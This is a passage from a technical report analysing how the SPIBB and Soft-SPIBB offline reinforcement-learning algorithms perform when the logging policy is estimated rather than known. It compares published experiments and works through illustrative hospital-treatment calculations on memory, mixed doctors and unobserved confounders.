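An estimated baseline would probably do worse in a real application than in these experiments. All 2,000 datasets come from the same logging policy. If it is the one that Nadjahi and colleagues describe, both it and the neural clone are smooth functions computed by neural networks. Doctors' decisions are likely harder to imitate. The clone also sees the same position and velocity as the logging policy, while a doctor sees things that the records leave out. Even with these advantages, the neural clone performed 17% worse than the logging policy at 10,000 transitions.

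Simão and colleagues also had the advantage of choosing settings through a parameter search, presumably by testing the trained policies in the simulator, which a hospital can't do. SPIBB used a threshold of 3 pseudo-counts for the larger datasets and 1 for the smaller ones, and Soft-SPIBB used budgets of 0.6 and 0.8. They report that performance was stable over a wide range of settings, especially for Soft-SPIBB, so this advantage may not matter much. One continuous task isn't enough to establish how much estimating the baseline reduces performance, and later experiments don't all agree with this one.

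### Why an estimate can beat the true policy

In the random MDPs, both algorithms performed slightly better on average with the estimated baseline, although the estimate itself performed slightly worse than the logging policy. Simão and colleagues base on this result their argument that the trained policy can benefit from lucky errors in the estimate and avoid unlucky ones.

A state with two treatments shows when this works. The calculations here and under the next heading are original illustrations, not results from the paper. Suppose treatment G cures 80% of patients and treatment B cures 20%, and the doctors choose each half the time, so they cure 50%. The records contain eight patients in this state, and the threshold is 7. At most one treatment can reach the threshold, so SPIBB copies the baseline here without changes. If $x$ of the eight patients got G, the policy trained with the estimate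 cures

$$0.2 + 0.6\cdot\frac{x}{8}$$

of future patients. Over many datasets $x$ averages 4, so the cure rate averages 50%, the same as with the true policy. Within a single state, the errors do cancel out.

Now suppose an earlier, well-observed decision leads either to this state or to a standard therapy known to cure exactly 50% of patients. In the estimated MDP, the value of the estimated baseline in this state is the share of recorded patients who recovered, so the program sends patients here only if at least five of the eight recovered. The table compares this with the case where there is no alternative, and with a version in which G always cures and B never does.

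| Situation | Average, true baseline | Average, estimated baseline | 1%-quantile, estimated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 |
| Alternative, G cures 80% and B 20% | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| Alternative, G always cures and B never | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.500 |

If outcomes are certain, the records are enough to calculate exactly how good the copied policy is. The program uses the state when the estimate happens to favor G and avoids it otherwise, so it can only gain. Simão and colleagues describe this mechanism.

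When outcomes vary, eight patients can recover by luck even though most of them got B. The program then sends future patients into a state where it will mostly give them B. This happens in about 4% of datasets and lowers the 1%-quantile from 0.500 to 0.425, while the average still rises. In the random MDPs, small datasets also lead to a slightly better average but worse results at the bottom.

The explanation therefore holds, but only if the alternative has a similar value. If the standard therapy cured 80%, the program would almost always choose it, and even if outcomes were certain, the average gain would shrink from 0.068 to 0.003.

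### An effect of copying only rare actions

Another effect, which doesn't require an alternative path, may also contribute. The count estimate is correct on average over all datasets, but SPIBB copies an action's estimated probability only when the action's count is below the threshold, and in those datasets the estimate tends to be too low.

Suppose doctors give G with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the records contain 20 patients in this state. B's count is below 7 in 61% of datasets. In those datasets, SPIBB gives B a probability of 0.3 if it uses the true baseline, or B's observed share if it uses the estimate. If the optimizer drops B in the other 39%, B's probability averages 0.18 over all datasets with the true baseline and 0.14 with the estimate. The difference goes to G, which raises the average cure rate by about 2.4 percentage points.

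The effect can be stronger with Soft-SPIBB. In the hospital example, 36% of datasets contain no case of treatment D. In those datasets, Soft-SPIBB has to keep D's probability at 0.05 with the true baseline, while the estimated baseline already sets it to zero. In most of the datasets where D appears, the budget is large enough to remove nearly all of its probability under either baseline. With a weight of $1/\sqrt N$, a budget of 0.1 and eight patients on B, the trained policy gives D 1.8% of the time on average with the true baseline and 0.5% with the estimate, assuming D looks worst and the budget is used to move its probability to B. This would fit the published results, since Simão and colleagues call the outcome for Soft-SPIBB surprising and describe the gain for SPIBB as slight.

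Taking rare actions less often helps only if they are mostly worse than the common ones. This is probably true in the random MDPs, because the generator starts from a policy that gives worse actions less probability and then shifts some of that probability at random. If a rare action, such as a seldom-used treatment, were the best one, taking it less often would do harm.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by estimating the baseline from a second dataset and training on the first. The estimate would still vary, and the program could still avoid states where the estimate is bad, so the gain that Simão and colleagues describe should remain. The effect of copying only rare actions would disappear, because a low count in one dataset doesn't make the estimate from another dataset low. The 2020 paper doesn't include such a test.

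In the helicopter task, the estimates lowered the average in every comparison. This is consistent with both explanations, because both require an estimate that is right on average and varies around the truth. The pseudo-count clone's error was nearly the same in every dataset, so the program couldn't benefit from luck.

### The same surprise in importance sampling

Statisticians have known a similar result for decades. To compare two treatments with observational data, they often weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that patient received. The probability of treatment given a patient's characteristics is called the propensity score. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, show that weighting with a flexible estimate of this score, rather than the true score, gives an efficient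 estimate of the average treatment effect, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

The finding by Hanna and colleagues mentioned earlier is the counterpart for importance sampling in MDPs. For a single decision, a short calculation shows why it holds. Suppose $n$ patients are in the same state, and the program wants to know the value of a new policy $\pi$. Importance sampling with the count estimate gives

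$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_j)}{\hat\pi_b(a_j)}\,r_j = \sum_a \frac{N(a)}{n}\cdot\frac{\pi(a)}{N(a)/n}\,\hat R(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat R(a)$$

where the sums over $a$ include only treatments that occur in the records. The observed shares cancel. If the true probabilities are in the denominator instead, each treatment keeps an extra factor of $N(a)/(n\,\pi_b(a))$, which averages 1 but varies from dataset to dataset and adds only noise.

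In the hospital example, ten of 20 patients got A and eight got B. Suppose A is always worth 0.6 and B 0.7, and the new policy gives each half the time, so its true value is 0.65. With the true probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, importance sampling estimates

$$\frac{1}{20}\left(10\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.45}\cdot 0.6 + 8\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.40}\cdot 0.7\right) \approx 0.683$$

With the estimated probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, the result is exactly 0.65.

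The same explanation does not account for SPIBB's better averages. The right-hand side of the equation, $\sum_a \pi(a)\hat R(a)$, is the value of the new policy in the estimated MDP. SPIBB evaluates policies in that MDP whether the baseline is known or estimated, so it already has this advantage when the baseline is known. Using an estimated baseline only changes which policies SPIBB may choose.

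*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for this reading. It shows that estimating the probabilities has much the same effect as adding a model of the rewards to importance sampling. If the evaluation method already includes a correct model of the action values, estimating the probabilities no longer reduces its variance in large samples.

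If the effect of copying only rare actions is real, both surprises depend on using the same data twice. Hanna and colleagues tested this for importance sampling on a 4 × 4 grid. Using a policy estimated from the evaluation data gave a lower mean squared error than using the true policy at every sample size. Using a policy estimated from a separate dataset gave a much higher error when data were scarce, and only approached the accuracy of the true policy as the data grew. Estimating the policy from both datasets combined was also worse than estimating it from the evaluation data alone. This comparison between shared and separate data is missing for SPIBB.

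Neither result promises much for small datasets. The advantage that Hanna and colleagues prove for estimated probabilities holds only as the sample grows. Zhou and colleagues split the mean squared error into a variance term that shrinks with $1/n$ and a remainder, due to bias, of order at most

$$\frac{(k+1)\,C^{2T}R_{max}^2}{n^{3/2}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $n$ is now the number of trajectories, $T$ is the length of a trajectory and $k$ is the number of earlier steps that the estimated policy takes into account. $C$ limits how much more probability the new policy can give an action than any candidate for the logging policy does, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability that any candidate gives an action. With $C = 1.25$ and 20 decisions, $C^{2T}$ is already about 7,500. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon$ to be above zero, so it doesn't cover a count estimate that gives treatment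 D a probability of zero.

This exponential growth resembles the example in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, but there the estimated probabilities are too low at every step on the path to the target state, regardless of the data. A count estimate from the evaluation data is too low only where the action is underrepresented in those data, so its errors partly offset chance variation in the sample.

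The neural network that best imitates the logging policy isn't necessarily the most useful one for evaluation either. Hanna and colleagues used 400 trajectories from each of two simulated robots, a hopper and a running cheetah, and chose the network that best predicted held-out actions. Evaluation with this network was more accurate than with the true logging policy for the hopper, but the difference was not statistically significant for the cheetah. However, a smaller network that predicted the hopper's actions less well had about 25% less evaluation error.

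Evaluation and copying differ most clearly in how much detail the estimated policy should have. Both papers find that letting the estimate depend on earlier states and actions can make importance sampling more accurate in large samples, even if the true policy depends only on the current state. The more detailed estimate captures more of the chance patterns in the data, so the weights can correct for them. A program that copies the estimate would repeat those patterns with new patients. It would also have to divide the 20 patients in the hospital example into smaller groups by their earlier treatments, making the estimated probabilities of rare treatments even less reliable.

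## Do later experiments agree?

Later experiments don't settle how much performance SPIBB loses with an estimated logging policy. Laroche and colleagues write on their project page that the 2020 paper proves that SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB "keep their guarantees" with a logging policy learned by behavior cloning. Sharma and colleagues, however, write that SPIBB's performance "significantly deteriorates" with an estimated policy.

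The project page refers to the theorem with the baseline-estimation term, so SPIBB could do much worse with an estimated baseline and still stay within the bound. "Keep" is also too strong while two steps of the proof are incomplete.

The measurements themselves conflict. In the 2020 experiments on random MDPs, the harm to the worst results had almost disappeared at around 100 trajectories, but Sharma and colleagues found a loss in a grid world with datasets of similar size.

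### A careless expert

Sharma and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent with four moves has to get from the bottom left to the top right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the environment makes a random move. The logging policy is a "careless" expert that acts optimally in most cells but picks the worst action with probability 0.9 in a few of them. The researchers sampled 500 datasets of 10 to 500 trajectories each. They tried count thresholds from 1 to 30 and settled on 20 for SPIBB and two other algorithms.

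SPIBB's CVaR fell "significantly" when they replaced the true logging policy with an estimate. Elsewhere in the paper they use the 5%-CVaR. They show the drop only in a plot, so its size is hard to quantify. They also don't name the estimator they used in the grid or discuss how the estimate affected SPIBB's average performance.

Their own algorithm, Decision Points RL (DPRL), did better than SPIBB, but this result is weaker evidence about the effect of estimation. DPRL defers to the expert, so it falls back on the real logging policy, while SPIBB with an estimated policy falls back on the estimate.

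The same asymmetry affects their test on five Atari games. They recorded 100,000 transitions per game from a mixture of two policies. According to the appendix, half the actions come from a fully trained network and half from the same network earlier in training, whereas the main text describes an expert that takes the worst action half the time. For SPIBB, they estimated this policy with random forests, and the best threshold ranged from 5 to 30 across games. DPRL performed well across the games. Sharma and colleagues had built the logging policy and could have given it to SPIBB, but they ran SPIBB only with the estimate.

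Their last test used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It had 29 features per state, 16 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and 500 patient stays for training, with about 58 decisions each. DPRL was the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own decisions, and it deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time. It is unclear why SPIBB did not beat them. The evaluation relied on an estimated clinician policy, which Sharma and colleagues expect to be imperfect in parts of the state space.

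### Removing unsafe actions from the estimate

Galesloot and colleagues estimated the baseline by counting in all four of their benchmarks and ran each experiment 1,000 times. They never ran SPIBB with the true policy, so their results show how it performs with an estimated baseline, but not how much worse that is than using the true one.

| Benchmark | States | Actions | Threshold | Random share of the logging policy |
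|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with five traps | 50 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| Wet Chicken (a boat above a waterfall) | 26 | 5 | 7 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake (a slippery grid with holes) | 64 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| Pacman (a maze with two ghosts) | 117,649 | 4 | 3 | 50% |

The last column follows from their formula for the logging policy, which mixes a sensible policy with a uniformly random one.

They compared ordinary SPIBB with a shielded version. The shield computes, for every action, the worst-case probability of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state. It removes actions for which this probability is 0.8 or less (0.99 or less in Pacman). If no action passes, it keeps the best one and any that come close. The shield also changes the estimated baseline. Write $A_{safe}(s)$ for the actions that remain. Each of them gets

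$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) + \frac{1}{|A_{safe}(s)|}\sum_{a' \notin A_{safe}(s)} \hat\pi_b(a'|s)$$

and the removed actions get zero.

The shield matters most in states where the logging policy is estimated worst. If a state's only record shows an unsafe action, ordinary SPIBB always takes that action there. With the shield, if two safe actions remain, each gets a probability of 0.5. In a state with no records where one of four actions is unsafe, the uniform default would choose the unsafe action 25% of the time, and the shield reduces this to zero.

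The equal split can also give probability to actions that never appear in the data. If the shield removed treatment C in the hospital example, it would divide C's estimated probability of 0.10 equally among the other three treatments. D, which no doctor in the records chose, would go from zero to 0.033, provided the shield accepts it, and SPIBB would copy that value. Dividing C's share in proportion to the existing probabilities would leave D at zero.

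On small datasets, the shielded methods performed better on average, and their advantage was generally larger in the 1%-CVaR, the average over the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, the unshielded methods trained on small datasets often failed to reach the goal and still took unsafe actions. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

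Some of the unshielded failures probably come from the logging policy itself rather than from errors in estimating it. In Frozen Lake, that policy moves at random half the time, so even a perfect copy would probably fall into holes. The shield also has information that SPIBB lacks, namely which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. In the random MDPs, the formula for the transition probabilities gives a margin of ±0.83 after seven observations, so at such counts the shield must rely mostly on this extra information. Running the shielded and unshielded versions with the true baseline as well would show how much of the gain comes from correcting the estimate.

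### Sepsis records

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extended Soft-SPIBB to several objectives, requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each. Their method assumes access to the logging policy, and a footnote refers to the 2020 paper for the case where it is estimated. They supplied the true policy in their simulated grids. In their sepsis experiment, the clinicians had no written policy, so their probabilities had to be estimated from the records.

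The records cover 20,954 patients, sorted into 750 states, with 25 dose combinations. One objective was survival, scored from −100 to 100. The other was a penalty of 10 each time the policy chose a treatment with fewer than ten records in that state.

| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Unconstrained, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective Soft-SPIBB, survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
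| Multi-objective Soft-SPIBB, both objectives | 86.8 | 2.5 |

These scores are averages over ten random splits of the patients, estimated from held-out records. A score of 97.7 would mean almost every patient survives, which is hard to believe. It suggests that the evaluation is too optimistic about policies far from current practice. Satija and colleagues warn against reading the results as a sign that the policies are ready for use.

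The constraint changed what the policies recommend. In 722 of the 750 states, the clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The unconstrained policy recommended them in 562 of those states, and the constrained policy with both objectives in 93. Part of that reduction comes from the penalty on rare treatments, since an unconstrained policy trained with the same penalty scored almost the same. The survival-only policy is clearer evidence for an estimated baseline, because it stayed close to the clinicians on both measures.

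Rare records were also useful. When Satija and colleagues deleted every state-treatment pair with fewer than 100 records from the training data, the unconstrained method's survival score fell to 11.3. In the arthritis study described earlier, restricting the policy to common treatments seemed to help. The two findings are compatible because a program can learn from the outcomes of a rare treatment without recommending that treatment.

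The theory gives no useful guarantee for this experiment. With 70% of the patients used for training, $\delta' = 0.05$ and the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the baseline-estimation term is about 27,700 on a scale that runs from −100 to 100.

### Neural versions

Atari games would be a natural large-scale test of SPIBB with a cloned policy. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) compared several algorithms on 10 million transitions per game and treated the logging policy as unknown. They described SPIBB-DQN, the neural version of SPIBB, and noted that it could use an estimated policy. They left it out of the experiments because it had no implementation for deep networks that worked without pseudo-counts, and building one would have required many design choices. The benchmark is therefore no evidence for or against SPIBB,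 although it shows how hard SPIBB was to apply outside small problems.

Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later built such a version, deep-SPIBB. It follows Soft-SPIBB but replaces counts with a neural estimate of how unfamiliar a state is, $\hat u(s)$, and weights a change in the probability of an action by

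$$\hat u(s,a) = \frac{\hat u(s)}{\sqrt{\hat\pi_b(a|s)}}$$

With count estimates, this gives the usual $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. With a neural clone, the estimated policy determines both what the program copies and how far it may deviate. In the hospital example, D has no records, so a count-based weight would be infinite. If a network gives D a probability of 0.05, D gets the same weight as a treatment with a single record, and the program may use part of its budget to recommend D more often. If the network gives D a probability of 0.0001, the weight is 22 times as large.

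In experiments, deep-SPIBB consistently outperformed methods that used the same uncertainty estimates to lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and it did at least as well as the other algorithms tested. Since deep-SPIBB always clones the logging policy, these comparisons don't measure how much performance it loses by using a clone instead of the true policy.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that a user can always recover the logging policy's performance by shrinking the budget, however bad the uncertainty estimates are. In a footnote, they say the cloned policy may contain errors too, but they expect predicting actions to be easier than estimating uncertainty. They may be right, but a budget of zero returns the cloned policy, which did clearly worse than the logging policy in the helicopter task.

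### Why the findings differ

The 2020 random MDPs and the grid of 2024 differ in several ways at once.

| | Simão and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | New random MDP in each run, 50 states | One grid, 100 states |
| Logging policy | Stochastic, favors better actions | Optimal in most cells, usually wrong in a few |
| Trajectories | 10 to 2,000 | 10 to 500 |
| Threshold | 7 | 20 |
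| Estimator | Counts | Not named |
| Repetitions | 250,000 | 500 datasets |
| Bad results | 1%-quantile | CVaR |

No experiment has tested these differences one at a time. The calculations below are this report's own reasoning about which ones could matter, and they assume that Sharma and colleagues also estimated the policy by counting.

Coverage is probably the main reason. The shortest route through the grid takes 18 moves, and each has a 7.5% chance of going somewhere unintended, so about 75% of episodes leave the planned route at least once. With few trajectories, some of these detours lead to cells without any records. The true policy still makes the best move in most such cells, while the policy estimated from counts moves at random. In the random MDPs, the logging policy spreads its choices over more actions and there are half as many states, so the records should have fewer gaps.

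The careless cells make this worse. If such a cell has five independent visits, the expert takes the worst action on all five in 59% of datasets, and the estimate then gives that action probability 1. Suppose the worst action leads away from the goal and the next cell leads straight back. If the expert otherwise picks the best move, it gets past the cell on 11.5% of attempts, so it needs about nine attempts on average. The copy gets past only when a random transition moves it in the right direction, which takes 40 attempts on average. The copy could therefore perform very badly on some datasets.

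This problem would be harder to detect in the benchmarks of Galesloot and colleagues, where every action has a probability of at least 0.125. After 20 visits, the chance that a given action is missing from the records is at most 7%, compared with 36% for treatment D in the hospital example.

A higher threshold also increases the effect of estimation errors. With 20 patients in the hospital example and a threshold of 7, SPIBB usually copies only C and D. Replacing the true probabilities with estimates then shifts about 7% of the new policy's probability on average. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB copies the whole policy in almost every dataset, and the shift is about 13%. Sharma and colleagues chose 20 as a good value for all the algorithms, but a lower threshold might have suited the estimated version better. In the random MDPs, however, separate settings made no significant difference.

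The choice of safety measure probably explains little. If results followed a normal distribution, the 5%-CVaR would lie 2.06 standard deviations below the average and the 1%-quantile 2.33, so the 1%-quantile used in 2020 would be slightly stricter. The 5%-CVaR could be stricter if disasters were very rare but extreme, because the 1%-quantile can miss them.

The full results of the 2020 paper further reduce the conflict. In the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues also found a clear loss, which was larger for SPIBB than for Soft-SPIBB. Sharma and colleagues tested only SPIBB, so their finding doesn't contradict the claim that Soft-SPIBB tolerates a poor estimate. On balance, the evidence supports Sharma and colleagues' warning for SPIBB when data are scarce or the logging policy leaves many states unvisited, but not a general claim that estimating the baseline ruins the method.

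### What a decisive experiment would vary

A decisive experiment would train SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB on the same datasets, using the true logging policy and several estimates of it. It would cover both the random MDPs and the grid, with logging policies from nearly deterministic to nearly random, and run every combination at several thresholds or budgets. If, at a fixed threshold, the gap in results between the true and estimated baselines grew as the logging policy became more deterministic, coverage would be the likely cause.

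Two hybrid baselines would help show what causes the loss. One would use the true policy in unvisited states and the estimate everywhere else, and the other would do the reverse. If using the true policy in unvisited states removed most of the loss, better estimates for visited states would help little, and a hospital would do better to ask its doctors what they do in cases missing from its records.

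The experiment should report, separately for each environment, the average, the 1%-quantile, the 1%-CVaR and the share of datasets on which the new policy does worse than the logging policy by more than the permitted slack. With 1,000 repetitions, the 1%-CVaR is an average of only ten results, so 10,000 or more repetitions would be better.

Hospital records alone can't answer the question, because nobody knows the true policy behind them. Researchers could instead fit a treatment policy and a patient simulator to real records, treat both as the truth and generate new datasets from them. The fitted policy would have to be more complicated than the models used to estimate it, because if both were neural networks of the same kind, the test would make estimation look easier than it is.

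## What if one policy cannot describe the logged decisions?

The improvement bound assumes that a single policy chose every logged action based only on the recorded state. Hospital data can violate this assumption in at least three ways: a doctor may remember what she did yesterday, different doctors may follow different plans, and all of them may see things that nobody records. Memory is mostly harmless if the program weights its counts correctly. Different plans do lasting harm mainly when the state omits something that affects the outcome, or when the model of the doctors is too simple. Unrecorded information causes errors that remain no matter how much data is collected.

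### Doctors who remember

Suppose a doctor gives every patient with a certain infection an antibiotic for exactly five days and then stops. If the recorded state is the same on all six days, no policy that reads only the state can reproduce this. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that a memoryless policy can still match the doctor in a weaker sense. Take any policy $\pi$ that starts each trajectory with a blank memory, and define

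$$\tilde\pi(a|s) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d^{\pi}(s,a')}$$

where $d^\pi$ is the occupancy. Then $\tilde\pi$ has exactly the same occupancy as $\pi$. Performance depends only on occupancy, so it also has the same performance.

The proof uses the fact that visits to a state must come from somewhere. Writing $d^\pi(s)$ for the sum in the denominator,

$$d^{\pi}(s') = \mathbb{P}(s_0 = s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s)\,\tilde\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

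The doctor's memory does not appear in this equation, because the environment responds only to the current state and action. The occupancy of $\tilde\pi$ satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the antibiotic has an occupancy of 4.52 and stopping has 0.77, so $\tilde\pi$ stops with probability 0.146 every day. Its courses differ widely from the doctor's. Only 7% last exactly five days, 15% of patients get no antibiotic, and 21% get it for ten days or more. If short courses let the infection return, $\tilde\pi$ is worse than what the doctor does. But in that case the number of days already treated affects the outcome, so the recorded state is incomplete and the theorem doesn't apply.

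For a cloned baseline, the theorem means that there is a memoryless policy worth cloning, even if the doctors' own policy is too complicated to estimate. The plain count estimate doesn't converge to it, however. In the example, one in six recorded decisions is a stop, so plain counting gives 0.167 instead of 0.146. If each day of treatment earns a reward of 1, the resulting clone has a value of 4.0, compared with the doctor's 4.52, and more patients don't close the gap. Laroche and colleagues give a corrected estimate that replaces the plain counts with discounted ones. A record from day $t$ of a stay, counting from zero, adds $\gamma^t$ to the count instead of 1. Writing $N_\gamma(s,a)$ for the discounted count,

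$$\hat{\tilde\pi}(a|s) = \frac{N_\gamma(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} N_\gamma(s,a')}$$

This estimate leaves only ordinary sampling error. If the doctors have no memory, both estimates converge to the doctors' true policy. The estimated transition probabilities don't need weighting as long as the state is complete.

Laroche and colleagues use the theorem to extend the 2020 improvement bound to doctors with memory. They add a third difference to the proof, between the performance of $\tilde\pi$ and that of the doctors, which is zero. The extension works well for the baseline-estimation term, whose concentration lemma compares occupancies and holds for independent trajectories from any policy. It is less convincing for the other part of the bound, because SPIBB's proof cuts trajectories into longer steps, and $\tilde\pi$ produces different trajectories than the doctors do. The weighted estimate also no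 longer maximizes the likelihood of the records, which was the 2020 paper's reason for treating the estimated baseline as a possible logging policy. Both objections are original to this report.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover doctors who learn from one patient to the next. Laroche and colleagues handle this case by listing the policy used for each of the $N$ patients and imagining a doctor who picks one of those policies at random for each new patient. A memoryless policy can match this doctor, but the baseline is then average past practice. If the cure rate rose steadily from 50% to 70% while the hospital collected its records, the baseline is 60%, and a policy that cures 62% counts as an improvement even though it is worse than the doctors are now.

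### Two doctors with different plans

Suppose two doctors treat equal numbers of patients for two days. One gives drug X on both days and the other gives drug Y. Either course cures 80% of patients, but switching drugs after the first day cures only 20%. If the recorded state on the second day doesn't include the first day's drug, the clone gives X or Y with probability 0.5 each day. Half of its patients then get a mixed course, so it cures only 50% overall, even if it is estimated from a million records.

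Every recorded patient got the same drug on both days, so in the estimated MDP either drug appears to cure 80% of patients when given on the second day, whichever drug came first. The program therefore predicts an 80% cure rate for the clone and for every other combination of the two drugs. A chance difference in the data could lead it to choose X on the first day and Y on the second, which cures only 20%. SPIBB's count threshold doesn't prevent this, because all the counts are high.

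This example is consistent with the occupancy theorem, even though a doctor picked at random for each patient is a special case of a policy with memory. The theorem requires a complete state, which here must include the first day's drug because that drug affects the cure. With that state, the clone learns to continue X after X and Y after Y, as the doctors always do, and it cures 80% of patients. If the first drug had no effect on the second day, the clone would still mix the plans, but mixing would do no harm.

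In this example the records already contain the missing variable, so the programmer only has to add it to the state. Doing so enlarges the state space, and keeping the full treatment history would bring back the problem that most states never repeat.

Even when the state is complete, the clone is only as good as the average doctor. If one doctor cures 90% of patients and the other cures 50%, a policy that cures 70% satisfies the guarantee, although the first doctor's patients would have worse outcomes under it.

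### Estimating several policies at once

A single policy can also fit the data badly when actions are continuous. If one doctor gives 0 mg of a drug and another gives 10 mg, a clone that fits a single normal distribution to the doses will center on 5 mg, which neither of them gives. *Behavior Estimation from Multi-Source Data for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) instead models each trajectory as coming from one of $K$ policies. The method learns a vector for each trajectory and one for each policy, and assigns each trajectory to the policy whose vector has the largest inner product with the trajectory's vector. The policies share one network that predicts actions from the state and the policy's vector.

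They built this model into BRAC-v, an algorithm that penalizes a new policy for moving away from the estimated logging policy. Their version, LBRAC-v, measures the distance from the policy assigned to the current trajectory. To test it, they trained five agents on each of three simulated robots and recorded one million transitions from the first one, two, three, four or all five agents. With data from five agents, BRAC-v performed about half as well as it did with data from one, while LBRAC-v performed about the same.

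They also used standard benchmark datasets, where scores run from 0 to about 100. The table shows the results for two of the robots.

| Dataset | Sources | Plain clone | BRAC-v | LBRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | One agent | 29.0 | 31.1 | 100.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | One agent throughout its training | 11.8 | 0.6 | 81.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | Medium agent and expert | 111.9 | 0.8 | 98.1 |
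| Walker, medium | One agent | 6.6 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | One agent throughout its training | 11.3 | 0.9 | 76.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | Medium agent and expert | 6.4 | 81.6 | 109.7 |

BRAC-v nearly collapses on three of the four mixed datasets, which fits the explanation. But LBRAC-v also triples BRAC-v's score on the hopper's single-source data, so some of its advantage must have another cause. The comparison also favors LBRAC-v because the published scores use the best of five values of $K$ for each dataset. On the hopper's mixture of medium and expert data, a plain clone scored higher than both.

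Other results from the experiment with one to five agents suggest that a poor estimate of the logging policy is only part of the problem. CQL, which never estimates the logging policy, also got worse as the number of agents grew. Two older methods that use one flexible model for all the actions still performed well with more agents, so it may be enough to represent several peaks in the action distribution without identifying which agent produced each trajectory.

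SPIBB with a finite set of actions doesn't have the 5 mg problem, because a count estimate can give high probability to both 0 mg and 10 mg. Zhang and Kashima didn't test SPIBB. They report averages over five runs rather than worst cases, so their results are evidence about performance more than safety.

Sorting trajectories this way is also risky because the clusters may not correspond to different policies. In Zhang and Kashima's visualizations with small $K$, trajectories clustered by how much reward they earned. In hospital records, such clusters could correspond to sicker and healthier patients instead of different doctors, and a new patient's cluster would be unknown.

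### A severity sign missing from the record

Suppose half of the patients in the same recorded state are severely ill and half are mildly ill. The doctors can tell them apart by looking at them, but the record doesn't include the sign they use. They give an aggressive treatment to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Severe | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% |
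| Survival if untreated | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Survival under the doctors | 66% | 88% | 77% |
| Survival under the clone | 50% | 80% | 65% |

The doctors and the clone both treat half of all patients, but the clone picks them at random and does 12 percentage points worse. The clone is perfectly calibrated, so it would pass the calibration tests described earlier. More data shrinks the baseline-estimation term toward zero but does not reduce the actual loss, because the clone's 50% treatment rate is already correct.

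Among the patients whom the doctors treated, 70% survived. Among the untreated, 90% were mild cases, so $0.9 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.3 = 84\%$ survived. The records therefore make the treatment look harmful, although giving it to everyone would raise survival from 60% to 70%. With enough data, SPIBB withholds it from everyone. It predicts a survival rate of 84%, but the actual rate is 60%, which is lower than the clone's.

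The same error affects transitions and rewards. If survival is the next state, 84% is an estimated transition probability, and if it is a reward of 1, 84% is an estimated mean reward. Let $u$ be the hidden severity. As data accumulate, the estimated MDP approaches the first expression below, but a program that can't see $u$ needs the second:

$$\sum_u \mathbb{P}(u|s,a)\,P(s'|s,a,u) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_u \mathbb{P}(u|s)\,P(s'|s,a,u)$$

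They differ because the doctors' choice of $a$ depends on $u$. Statisticians call $u$ an unobserved confounder. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) studies the sequential form of the problem, in which the logging policy depends on a hidden state that also affects observations and rewards but is missing from the dataset. According to the paper, applying methods designed for ordinary MDPs to such data causes a non-negligible bias.

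No algorithm can produce a safe improvement in this example. A policy that ignores severity and treats a share $p$ of patients has a survival rate of $0.60 + 0.10p$, which is at most 70%, seven percentage points below the doctors' rate. The occupancy theorem doesn't help, because the memoryless policy that it guarantees will match the doctors has to depend on the severity sign.

Adding earlier treatments to the state solved the two-doctor example, but it can backfire here. If a doctor treated a patient yesterday, the patient's illness is probably severe, and a program trained on the records would learn this pattern. Once the program makes the decisions, yesterday's treatment no longer indicates severity, because the program chose it.

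### Sensitivity analysis

Since the records can't show how strongly a hidden variable influenced the doctors, Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, ask the user to set a limit on it. They consider one decision per patient. Let $\tilde e_t(x)$ be the probability that a patient with record $x$ gets treatment $t$, which is what a clone estimates. Let $e_t(x,y)$ be the true probability for patients with that record whose outcome under $t$ would be $y$. The sensitivity parameter $\Gamma \ge 1$ limits the ratio of their odds:

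$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e_t(x,y)\,/\,(1-e_t(x,y))}{\tilde e_t(x)\,/\,(1-\tilde e_t(x))} \le \Gamma$$

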